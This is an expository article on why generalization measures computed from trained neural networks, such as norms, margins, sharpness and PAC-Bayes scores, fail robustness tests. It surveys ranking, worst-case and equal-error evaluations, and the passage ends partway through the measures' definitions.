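# Why generalization measures computed after training often fail robustness tests

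## What a generalization measure is and why it is computed after training

Generalization is a model's ability to do well on data it was not trained on. A generalization measure is a number meant to track this ability. Researchers usually compute it from a trained neural network, without any new data, and hope that it rises and falls with the network's errors on such data. They have proposed many such measures, and much of deep learning theory has gone into the search for a good one. These measures have a poor record. Zhang and Louis (2025) found that small changes to training that barely affect a network's accuracy can shift a measure by orders of magnitude or reverse its trend.

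A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. An image classifier, the usual test case, takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights on a set of labelled examples, and the training error is the share of those examples that the finished network gets wrong. Users care about the chance of a mistake on a new example. Nobody can observe that chance, so practitioners estimate it by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples kept out of training. The generalization gap is the error on unseen data minus the training error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the standard theory assumes old and new examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so performance on unfamiliar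 kinds of pictures is a separate problem.

Training changes the network's weights in many small steps. The cross-entropy loss scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, so the loss is large for a confident mistake and above zero even for a correct prediction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch of examples to compute which change of the weights would lower the loss, then takes a step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Adam, a popular variant of SGD, adapts the step for each weight using a running record of that weight's recent gradients. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Interpolation is the point at which the network classifies every training example correctly. Training often continues past it because the loss is still above zero. Occasionally test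 accuracy starts to rise only long after interpolation, which researchers call grokking.

Some measures come with a theorem. A generalization bound is an upper limit on the error on unseen data that holds with a stated probability, say 95%, over the random draw of the training set. Other measures rest on a correlation or a plausible story. Zhang and Louis use "bound" and "measure" interchangeably, because they think that for modern networks even the bounds serve better as diagnostics than as guarantees. It is still worth keeping the words apart, since a bound can be perfectly true and of no use. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, sets up the problem with a standard bound that limits the gap to roughly

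$$\sqrt{p/m},$$

where $p$ is the number of weights and $m$ the number of training examples. Take a network with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images. The formula gives about 5.7, so the theorem guarantees that the gap is below 570%, before anyone has put in the constants. A bound of 100% or more is vacuous: no classifier can be wrong more often than always.

A vacuous bound might still be a good measure if it rises and falls with the generalization gap. Nagarajan suggests that someone who wants insight should care more about this than about numerical tightness. In his view, a bound that misses how the gap depends on the number of training examples has a deeper flaw than one that misses small variations due to training settings.

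### Why not just use a test set?

For the plain question of how good a given network is, a test set is the right answer. The guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a result about how far the average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. In the one-sided form that *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses, a fixed classifier satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

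$$\text{true error} \le \text{test error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of held-out examples. Put in 10,000 examples and 95% confidence. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00015, and the square root of that is 0.012. So a network that errs on 8.0% of the held-out images has a true error below about 9.2%. (An interval that limits the error on both sides is a little wider, about 1.4 points each way.) The number of weights appears nowhere in the formula, which works as well for a network with ten billion weights as for one with ten. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* notes that 10,000 is also the size of the test set in many popular benchmarks. Precision is expensive, though: halving the margin of 1.2 points takes four times as many examples.

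The classifier must be fixed, meaning that it must not depend on the examples used to evaluate it, so the same formula does not apply to the training error. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates this with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives every new case the label of the most similar training example. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero, however bad the rule is on new cases. Nagarajan explains the error in the argument more formally. For any one classifier, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that misleading datasets are rare. It does not specify which datasets those are, so a training procedure could in principle return, for every dataset, a classifier for which that dataset is misleading. Reusing a test set causes the same problem. If a team tries a second model because the first did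 badly on the test set, the test set has influenced its choice, and the second score is no longer an unbiased estimate.

So why compute anything else? Nagarajan gives three motives: explanation, prediction and design.

A test score explains nothing. It amounts to the statement that the network does well on unseen data because it did well on some unseen data, and the puzzle is how training arrived at such a network from the training examples alone. Nagarajan infers a rule for explanations: whoever explains the success should use no more information than the learner had. Most generalization measures obey it, and use only the training set and the trained network. (He questions the rule himself near the end of the thesis, where he estimates test error very accurately from unlabelled data.)

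Predicting generalization without a test set saves labelled data, which costs money and could be used for training instead. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) makes this argument for PAC-Bayes bounds, which need only training data and so could free the whole dataset for learning. Often the aim is just to rank a dozen candidate networks, and then the measure's absolute value doesn't matter as long as the order is right.

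Researchers hope to use generalization measures to design better training methods. If a quantity governs generalization, they could add it to the training objective so that training optimizes it directly. They would then test the measure by checking whether the resulting networks generalize better.

A correlation in one favourable setting is not enough for any of these three purposes. A measure that grows a thousandfold when the learning rate changes cannot rank networks trained with different learning rates, and it is also a doubtful explanation of generalization. Zhang and Louis observe that the performance of deep networks is, to a first approximation, insensitive to modest changes in size, optimizer or stopping point. They argue that a measure capturing the factors behind that performance should be about equally insensitive.

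### The random-label experiment

Classical theory is based on the class of functions that an architecture can represent, before its weights are given particular values. The best-known measure of the size of this class is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in every possible way, but never four, so their VC dimension is three. If the VC dimension is small relative to the amount of data, the training error is close to the true error for every function in the class, including whichever one training returns. This approach is appealing because the VC dimension is available before training begins.

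Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed why it cannot explain the success of deep networks. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". They then trained standard networks on this data with the same settings as for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels even though there was no pattern to learn. The runs in the table used no weight decay and no random cropping of the images.

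| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing among ten classes scores 10%. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes and about a million training images, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any tuning of its settings for that task. The networks also fitted the training data when the researchers replaced the images with noise.

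The two Inception runs on CIFAR-10 use the same architecture, training images and optimizer, and both end with zero training error. The generalization gap is about 14 points with true labels and about 90 with random labels. Any measure that depends only on the architecture has the same value for both runs. A bound based on such a measure must therefore allow a gap of about 90 points, which makes it uninformative about the network trained on true labels. The same objection applies to some quantities that take the training algorithm into account, such as uniform stability, which measures how much the result can change when one training example changes but does not depend on the labels.

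Regularization, which covers techniques such as weight decay that limit what a network can fit, might reduce the class of functions to a manageable size. Zhang and colleagues tested this by turning these techniques off. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on true labels with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% without either. The techniques help, but most of the performance does not depend on them. They also do not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on them.

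The two finished networks in the experiment have the same architecture but different weights, so the reason one generalizes better might be visible in the weights. Researchers therefore turned to measures computed after training. Zhang and colleagues had found that, on linear models, SGD settles on a solution of small norm, meaning that the weights are small overall, although many other solutions fit the data equally well. This suggested looking at the size of the weights. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) listed what a good measure should do. It should be much lower after training on true labels than on random ones. It should fall when extra hidden units improve generalization. Among networks that all have zero training error but come from different optimizers or settings, it should rise and fall with the test error.

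They also described how a measure computed on a single network can still lead to a theorem. The method is to sort all the networks an architecture can represent by the measure and consider only those at or below the trained network's value. This smaller class may have a modest capacity even when the whole class does not. Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of this approach because the classical theorems concern classes of models, whereas low norm or short description is a property of an individual model, and they know of no theorem that ties such a property to good generalization. Their objection is somewhat too strong for norms, since sorting by norm does yield classes and there are theorems about them. But with few exceptions, the resulting bounds for deep networks are very far from the true error, so the case for a particular norm rests mostly on whether it tracks the generalization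 gap in experiments.

### Different weights, same function

Measures computed from the weights face a difficulty that counting does not, because many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. Most networks pass their signals through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. In the smallest two-layer network, with a first weight of 2, a ReLU, and a second weight of 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 6. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives 20 × 0.3, which is again 6. The outputs match for every other input too, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. In a full-sized network, rescaling two successive layers this way changes no predictions, so the training and test errors stay the same.

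If a network multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3, changing the weights to 20 and 0.3 leaves the output at 6 but raises the sum of the squared weights from 13 to about 400. It also makes the output more sensitive to small disturbances. Adding 0.1 to the second weight used to raise the output from 6 to 6.2, and now raises it to 8. Some measures, such as the path norm, are unaffected by this change. The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from input to output, and the product is 6 in both cases. But it does change if both weights are made ten times smaller, which makes the output a hundred times smaller without changing the ranking of the classes or any of the network's answers. For this reason, Neyshabur and colleagues divide norms by the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds that of the best wrong class.

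Normalization layers, which are common in modern architectures, weaken the link between a network's weights and the function it computes. Such a layer rescales the signals passing through it to a standard average and spread, so multiplying the weights just before it by a positive constant doesn't change its output. Zhang and Louis call a network scale-invariant if its output stays the same when all its weights are multiplied by any positive constant, and they note that normalization makes many networks effectively scale-invariant. In such a network, the overall size of the weights doesn't affect its predictions. The size still depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the length of training, so a measure that includes it will depend on them too.

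The measures computed after training fall into four main families. Norm and margin measures combine the size of the weights with how clearly the network separates the classes. Sharpness measures record how fast the training loss rises when the weights are perturbed. PAC-Bayes scores grow with the network's distance from a guess fixed beforehand, and compression bounds grow with the number of bits needed to describe the network. A stress test makes a controlled change to one condition, either the difficulty of the data, the number of training examples, the training recipe or the length of training, and checks whether the measure follows the test error.

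## How measures are tested: rankings, worst cases and spread at equal error

A stress test needs a score for how closely a measure follows the error. Researchers have scored the same measures in several ways and reached different conclusions.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large comparison of generalization measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). Until then, most researchers had tried a new measure on only a few networks, often on toy problems. Jiang and colleagues computed more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, the usual type for images, which slide small filters across the picture. The networks used a compact design called Network-in-Network (NiN). The team varied seven training settings, or hyperparameters: batch size, learning rate, optimizer, weight decay, depth, width and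 the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Three values for each setting gave a grid of 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. The team trained this grid five times on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

Each training run stopped when the average cross-entropy loss on the training set reached 0.01. With a fixed number of passes through the data, some networks would have fitted the examples more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap. The threshold also makes the gap nearly equal to the test error. When a network misclassifies an example, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A network with an average loss of 0.01 therefore misclassifies at most 1.4% of the training examples.

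The basic score is Kendall's rank correlation coefficient. Take every pair of networks. Give the pair +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The coefficient τ is the average over all pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i-g_j),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the measure of network $i$, $g_i$ its gap and $N$ the number of networks. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1 and a random one about 0. If there are no ties, τ = 0.4 means that the measure orders 70% of the pairs correctly.

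A measure can have a respectable τ even if it only reflects a hyperparameter that the experimenter chose, such as depth. Deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps in this grid. Jiang and colleagues describe a hypothetical measure that captures a network's depth perfectly and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. It would score τ = 0.362 on their networks, about as much as the path norm.

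"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" addresses this with a "granulated" coefficient. It computes τ among the three networks that differ in only one of the seven settings, then averages τ over all 729 combinations of the other six to get a score ψ for that setting. The overall score Ψ is the mean of the seven ψ values. The depth measure drops to Ψ = 0.11 because it helps with one setting and is no better than guessing on the other six.

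The table gives both scores for the main families, with each measure's lowest ψ on any single setting. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input, and the spectral bound multiplies these norms across layers. Distance from initialization is how far training moved the weights from their random starting values. Magnitude-aware sharpness scales the disturbance of each weight to the weight's size. Gradient noise is the variance of SGD's update directions across batches. For comparison, the last row shows the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

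| Family | Measure | τ | Ψ | Lowest ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 (depth) |
| Margin | Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | −0.593 (dropout) |
| Norm | Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.516 (dropout) |
| Norm | Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.833 (dropout) |
| Norm | Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 (depth) |
| Norm | Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.049 (learning rate) |
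| Sharpness | Worst disturbance, magnitude-aware | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 (dropout) |
| Sharpness | Random disturbance, magnitude-aware | 0.365 | 0.315 | −0.215 (dropout) |
| PAC-Bayes | Original form | 0.293 | 0.360 | −0.086 (width) |
| Training process | Gradient noise at the end | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.119 (dropout) |
| Yardstick | True gap plus noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.360 (width) |

The spectral bound had a τ of −0.537, which means it put about three pairs in four in the wrong order and did worse than a measure with no information. Dropout partly explains why the norm measures did badly. More dropout usually narrows the generalization gap, but in these runs it went together with larger norms, so most of the norm measures predicted a wider gap. The path norm was the exception, with a positive score on all seven settings. The number of weights also ranked the networks backwards, because the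 bigger ones generalized better.

Sharpness measures did best. The magnitude-aware version that uses the worst-case perturbation has a higher Ψ than the noisy copy of the true gap, though its τ is far lower. Jiang and colleagues concluded that sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures were the most promising, but cautioned that they had studied only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets.

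### Does the measure explain anything beyond the settings?

A measure can have a good Ψ without directly affecting the gap. For example, raising the learning rate might separately lower the measure and narrow the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a test from the study of causality, conditional mutual information. Given some known settings, the score is the share of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap that is removed by knowing which has the larger measure. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) gives a small example of how networks are grouped by these settings, in which two learning rates and two depths make four groups, each containing networks with the same learning rate and depth. Jiang and colleagues took the lowest score over every choice of up to two known settings.

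The magnitude-aware sharpness measure got a mutual information score of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly above the 0.050 for a copy of the true gap with five points of noise. The spectral bound got 0.036 and the path norm got 0.024. The spectral bound ranks networks backwards, but this doesn't lower its score because mutual information ignores direction. Most of the spectral bound's information was about depth, and its score fell from roughly 0.22 to 0.08 when depth was among the known settings.

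A competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference asked entrants to devise measures that rank networks by their generalization gap. The organizers ranked entries only by conditional mutual information, according to *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020). Entrants could tune their measures on four tasks, and four held-back tasks decided the result. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) reports that the winning team relied on the networks' internal representations and on a modified margin computed at hidden layers. It also describes a later method that tests each network on synthetic images. Accuracy on those images predicts generalization very well, but it does not connect generalization to any property of the network.

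The organizers published the networks, and researchers kept using them. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) uses the same score, with depth, learning rate and batch size as the known settings for its residual networks. The held-out tasks are probably the competition's most useful feature, because someone who tries forty formulas on one pool of networks will find one that fits that pool.

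### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argue that a theory of generalization is only as strong as its weakest part, so a measure that represents a theory should work across all the conditions under study. They still compared pairs but summarized the results differently.

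Their unit is the environment, a pair of training recipes that differ in a single setting, for instance four blocks of layers against five with everything else equal. They train each recipe with ten random seeds, which gives 100 pairs of networks per environment. The sign-error is the share of pairs that the measure orders wrongly:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\operatorname{sign}(G'-G)\,\operatorname{sign}(C'-C)\big],$$

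where $G$ and $G'$ are the two gaps and $C$ and $C'$ the two values of the measure. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error in any environment. The granulated coefficient of Jiang and colleagues corresponds to the average.

Suppose a measure is tested in ten environments and orders all 100 pairs correctly in nine of them. In the tenth, where the depth goes from four blocks to five, it orders all 100 wrongly. The average sign-error is 10%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8, far above any measure in the table. The robust sign-error is 100%. Anyone who used this measure to choose between four and five blocks would choose wrongly every time, while a random choice would be wrong about half the time.

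Dziugaite and colleagues combined five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training set sizes and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN) into 1,000 recipes. From these they produced 10,000 runs, dropped 300 that did not fit the training data closely enough, and evaluated 24 measures on about 1.6 million comparisons. Two networks with nearly equal true errors can swap places by chance on a test set of 10,000 images, and no measure can predict such a swap. To reduce this noise, which the earlier study had left in, they weighted each pair by a confidence derived from Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 test images, pairs whose gaps differ by less than about two percentage points get no weight. Only 328 of the 4,000 environments in which width changed passed the filter, because extra width made so little difference to networks that were already very large.

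All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 100%. For each measure, there was at least one environment in which it ranked every pair that passed the filter in the wrong order. The filter removes pairs whose differences are too small to see.

The results for single settings are more useful:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly fell when the networks had more data. Some products of Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights) rose with more data, mostly in shallow and narrow networks.
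- **Learning rate.** Norm measures did better than the other families.
- **Depth.** Most measures failed in most environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better. The magnitude-aware flatness measure handled the step from three blocks to four and failed completely on the step from four to five. Almost all its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.
- **Width.** All the measures had a worst case near 100%, in the few environments that remained.

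On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure was much better than chance, even on average, at ranking networks that differed in depth. But Jiang and colleagues had found a ψ of 0.934 for the path norm and 0.824 for the best sharpness measure on the same kind of change. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout and those in the later one did not, and the ranges of the settings also differed. A measure that ranks one pool of networks well may not do so on another pool with the same basic architecture.

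The worst case may be too harsh a standard, because the maximum error over thousands of environments can only get worse as researchers add environments, and one unusual environment is enough to fail a measure. Dziugaite and colleagues also report the 90th percentile, and they call the failure of every measure the beginning of the evaluation, not its end. On SVHN alone, they found measures that are quite robust in 90% of the environments, with the path norm among the stronger ones. In another test, they fitted a straight line from each measure to the size of the generalization gap, choosing the line that minimized the worst error. Many measures beat a baseline that predicted a constant. The measures therefore carry information about generalization, but it doesn't hold in every environment.

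A simple example in the same work suggests why. A support vector machine separates two classes with the flat boundary farthest from the data. Its error has a provable upper bound that grows with the length of its weight vector. Doubling the vector after training, like rescaling a network's weights, raises the bound without changing any prediction. The length can track the error when the data and the training rule determine it in the usual way, but there is no reason to expect it to do so after an intervention that breaks this link.

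### Spread among networks with equal error

A ranking test checks only whether a measure and the test error change in the same direction. A measure that rises a millionfold while the test error rises by three points is still ranked correctly. When two networks have the same test error, the noise filter drops the pair, even if their measures differ a millionfold. Zhang and Louis designed a score for these pairs.

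They call it conditional measure spread, or CMS. Take all the runs with one dataset and one architecture. Keep the pairs whose test errors differ by at most a tolerance δ, say one percentage point. For each pair, take the absolute difference between the natural logarithms of the two measures. CMS is the median:

$$\mathrm{CMS}_\delta(C)=\operatorname*{median}_{|\hat\varepsilon_r-\hat\varepsilon_s|\le\delta}\;\big|\ln C_r-\ln C_s\big|,$$

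where $\hat\varepsilon_r$ is the test error of run $r$ and $C_r$ its measure. The logarithm makes the score independent of units, so multiplying a measure by ten changes nothing. To turn a CMS into a factor, raise $e$ to its power. A CMS of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks that perform equally well.

Some of this spread comes from the random seed. Excess CMS, or eCMS, removes that part. Zhang and Louis take the median for pairs with different training recipes and subtract the median for pairs that differ only in the seed. They set negative results to zero.

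The experiment covers two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and three architectures, NiN and the much deeper ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. In each of the six groups, one for each pairing of dataset and architecture, Zhang and Louis use seven learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and two optimizers, Adam and SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They also use two stopping rules, ending training after the first pass through the data with either 100% training accuracy or a training loss below 0.01. That makes 28 recipes per group, each with eight seeds. The table shows the median over the six groups at a tolerance of one point. The last column repeats the Ψ scores of Jiang and colleagues where their main results include a matching measure.

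| Measure | CMS | Typical factor | eCMS | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.154 |
| PAC-Bayes, magnitude-aware | 0.084 | 1.09 | 0.088 | – |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 | 0.194 | 0.121 |
| Sharpness, random disturbance, magnitude-aware | 0.238 | 1.27 | 0.284 | 0.315 |
| PAC-Bayes, original form | 0.516 | 1.7 | 0.638 | 0.360 |
| Spectral norms, averaged over layers | 0.857 | 2.4 | 1.064 | – |
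| Size of the weights | 0.895 | 2.4 | 1.102 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 | 1.18 | 0.311 |
| Distance from initialization | 1.405 | 4.1 | 1.612 | −0.341 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 46.1 | about 10²⁰ | 55.4 | – |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about 10²⁸ | 73.8 | – |

When two networks have test errors within one percentage point of each other, the magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure typically differs between them by 9%, the path norm by a factor of almost three, and the product of spectral norms by a factor on the order of 10^28. For most measures, eCMS is about as large as CMS or larger, so the seeds account for little of the spread. The typical differences above are medians, and the spread varies widely between groups. The path norm varies by a factor of about 1.3 among NiN networks on CIFAR-10 and almost five among ResNet-50 networks on Fashion-MNIST.

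CMS doesn't check whether a measure changes when the error does. This is its main weakness, and the first row shows it. All the runs in a group have the same architecture and hence the same number of weights, so the parameter count gets a perfect score of zero, as any constant would. Yet Jiang and colleagues found that the parameter count ranks networks backwards. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that a useful measure must be stable, but that a stable measure may be worthless. The path norm has a large spread at equal error but one of the better ranking scores. A measure that varies threefold among equally good networks can still rank well if it varies much more between good networks and bad ones.

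A second weakness is that raising a measure to a power changes its CMS, which helps explain the huge numbers at the bottom of the table. Taking the square root of any measure keeps the networks in the same order but halves every logarithm, and therefore the CMS. Taking the hundredth root could make the most erratic measure look stable. Conversely, a high power increases the CMS, and a product over many layers is in effect a high power of a typical layer's norm, so small shifts in each layer multiply into a large one.

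The factor of 10²⁸ mostly reflects depth. The data of Zhang and Louis include both the product of the spectral norms and a version that takes a root of the product, based on the number of layers, to reflect the average layer. Within one architecture, the two versions rank any set of networks identically. But the CMS of the product is about 7 times that of the averaged version for NiN, 58 times for ResNet-50 and 242 times for DenseNet-121. Each ratio is the same on both datasets, as expected from a fixed exponent. The averaged version varies by a factor of 2.4, which is less than the path norm.

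This makes CMS a poor basis for comparing families, although a bound that uses the product still contains the full 10²⁸. A fair comparison would have to judge each measure's spread at equal error relative to its spread between networks of different quality. Dividing the spread between recipes by the spread between seeds, instead of subtracting as Zhang and Louis do, would also fix the problem with powers, because both spreads scale in the same way.

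### Choosing a network for degraded images

A practical test is to use the measure to make a decision. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* for networks that must cope with degraded pictures. They trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on CIFAR-10-C, which adds common corruptions to the test images, and on CIFAR-10-P, which consists of sequences of small perturbations. The classes stay the same, and the gap here is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on the altered images.

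The first experiments repeated the earlier tests under the shift. Sharpness measures kept much of their ranking ability. Some families of measures that rank networks poorly on clean images did better on altered ones, though not uniformly. Calibration measures, which compare a network's stated confidence with its accuracy, had an average Ψ of 0.355 for NiN on CIFAR-10-C but below 0.1 for the two other architectures.

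The sign-errors depended strongly on which setting changed, and changes in learning rate were the hard case. For NiN on CIFAR-10-C, many measures ordered pairs of networks that differed in learning rate no better than chance, and some did worse. When weight decay changed, a broad set of measures was fairly reliable. In the older grid, by contrast, the best sharpness measure had a ψ of 0.762 for learning rate. Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes through the data, whereas Jiang and colleagues stopped at a fixed loss, so changing the learning rate in the newer benchmark can also change how closely a network fits its training data. The newer benchmark also uses altered images, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

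The decision test uses 26 sets of candidate networks. In each set, a measure selects one network without any information about the altered images. Normalized regret scores that choice from 0, for the network with the smallest gap in the set, to 1, for the network with the largest.

| How the network is chosen | Mean normalized regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure (magnitude-aware) | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
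| Sensitivity to changes in the input | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 |
| At random | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |
| Loss on clean validation images | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 |

Choosing a network by sharpness clearly beats choosing one at random. Its lead over clean validation accuracy is much less certain, since the intervals overlap widely and both methods led to a network from the best fifth in 57.7% of cases. Someone who has held back some ordinary labelled images may gain little from also computing sharpness. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because many candidate sets share architectures and training runs.

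A small gap does not guarantee high accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 75% accuracy on the altered images has a gap of 25 points. Another with 80% and 70% has a gap of only 10 points and ranks better, although it makes more mistakes on both the training and the altered images. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It should affect their main analysis less, because they include only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which get nearly every training example right. However, they did not fix this threshold in advance, and some comparisons between families change when they remove it. Training loss is also one of the selectors being compared, and the threshold narrows the range over which it can be tested.

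### What no bound can achieve

All these experiments found measures that work in some conditions and fail in others. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that this is unavoidable for a broad class of bounds, those that depend only on the training set, the trained classifier and the set of functions from which the classifier came. They call such a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error, with high probability, for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

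No such bound exists when the set of functions is rich compared with the data. Let $d$ be its VC dimension, and suppose that the training set has $n \le d/2$ examples. Then any estimate of the true error that uses only these ingredients misses by about

$$\frac{d-n}{4d} \ge \frac{1}{8}$$

for a large share of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

A small example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a set of functions can label 1,000 images in every possible way, and a coin toss decides the true label of each image. Two learning algorithms are trained on 500 of these images. The first returns one fixed function whenever that function fits the training data. Suppose this function happens to match all the true labels, so its error is zero. The second algorithm picks at random among all the functions that fit the training data. It has no information about the other 500 labels and gets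 about half of them wrong, so its true error over all 1,000 images is about 25%.

In both cases, whoever estimates the error sees a training set and a function that fits it perfectly, so they can't tell the cases apart. An estimate of 12.5% is off by 12.5 points either way, and any other estimate is further off in one of the cases. The same steps give the general formula. The unseen images make up a share $(d-n)/d$ of the total, and the second algorithm gets half of them wrong, so its error is $(d-n)/(2d)$. The best compromise is half of that, $(d-n)/(4d)$.

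The theorem does not cover the held-out test based on Hoeffding's inequality, because that test uses examples the theorem does not allow as inputs. Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers VC bounds, bounds with spectral, Frobenius or path norms, PAC-Bayes measures of sharpness, and some compression bounds. They acknowledge that other researchers may disagree about which measures it covers.

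One way out would be to let the bound depend on the learning algorithm as well. The stubborn algorithm would then be easy to judge, since its function is fixed in advance and its training error is an unbiased estimate. But another theorem shows that if an algorithm learns some part of a sufficiently rich set of problems well, no estimate of its error can be accurate on all the problems in the set. Gastpar and colleagues show this for a family of functions with 11 possible labels, in which any two functions agree on only one input in eleven. An algorithm that favours part of the family is either exactly right or wrong on about 91% of inputs, and the training data often fit both possibilities. Any estimate of its error has at most a 60% chance of being within 45 percentage points of the true value, which is little better than guessing between the two values at random.

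How much does this matter for real networks? The first proof averages over all possible labellings, and almost all of these are as patternless as the random labels in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues. Photographs and their true labels form a tiny and very regular corner of that space. The theorem also concerns numerical closeness, and a ranking asks for less. (A ranking that is meant to hold for every algorithm and all data fails for the same reason, though. The measure takes the same value in both cases of the example, whether the error is zero or 25%.)

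The obstacle disappears when a claim is limited to a stated range. Gastpar and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a bound for large networks to name either the data distributions for which it is tight or an assumption about the algorithm. Sharpness cannot work for all algorithms, but they allow that it might still estimate the error well for networks that SGD has trained from a random start. The SVHN result of Dziugaite and colleagues is already limited in this way. It covers one dataset, one type of network and one optimizer, and it identifies measures that order the networks well in nine environments out of ten.

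## Norm and margin measures when the optimizer or the length of training changes

Switching from SGD to Adam or training for longer often changes a network's test error very little, but it can greatly change the size of the weights, which every norm measure depends on.

### What the measures compute

Take a network with $d$ layers, weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_d$ and random starting values $W_1^0,\dots,W_d^0$. Zhang and Louis adopt these definitions from earlier comparisons:

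$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{size of the weights} &= \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i \|W_i\|_F^2}\\
\text{distance from initialization} &= \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i \|W_i-W_i^0\|_F^2}\\
\text{product of spectral norms} &= \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\prod_i \|W_i\|_2^2}\\
\text{path norm} &= \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_k f_{w^2}(\mathbf{1})_k}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, $\|W\|_2$ the spectral norm and $n$ the number of training examples. The term $f_{w^2}(\mathbf{1})_k$ is the score of class $k$ after squaring every weight and feeding the network an input of all ones. It sums the products of squared weights over all paths that end at class $k$. The inverse margin is proportional to $1/\gamma$. Zhang and Louis set $\gamma$ to a low percentile of the training margins, such as the 10th, because the smallest margin would depend on a single example, perhaps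 a mislabelled one.

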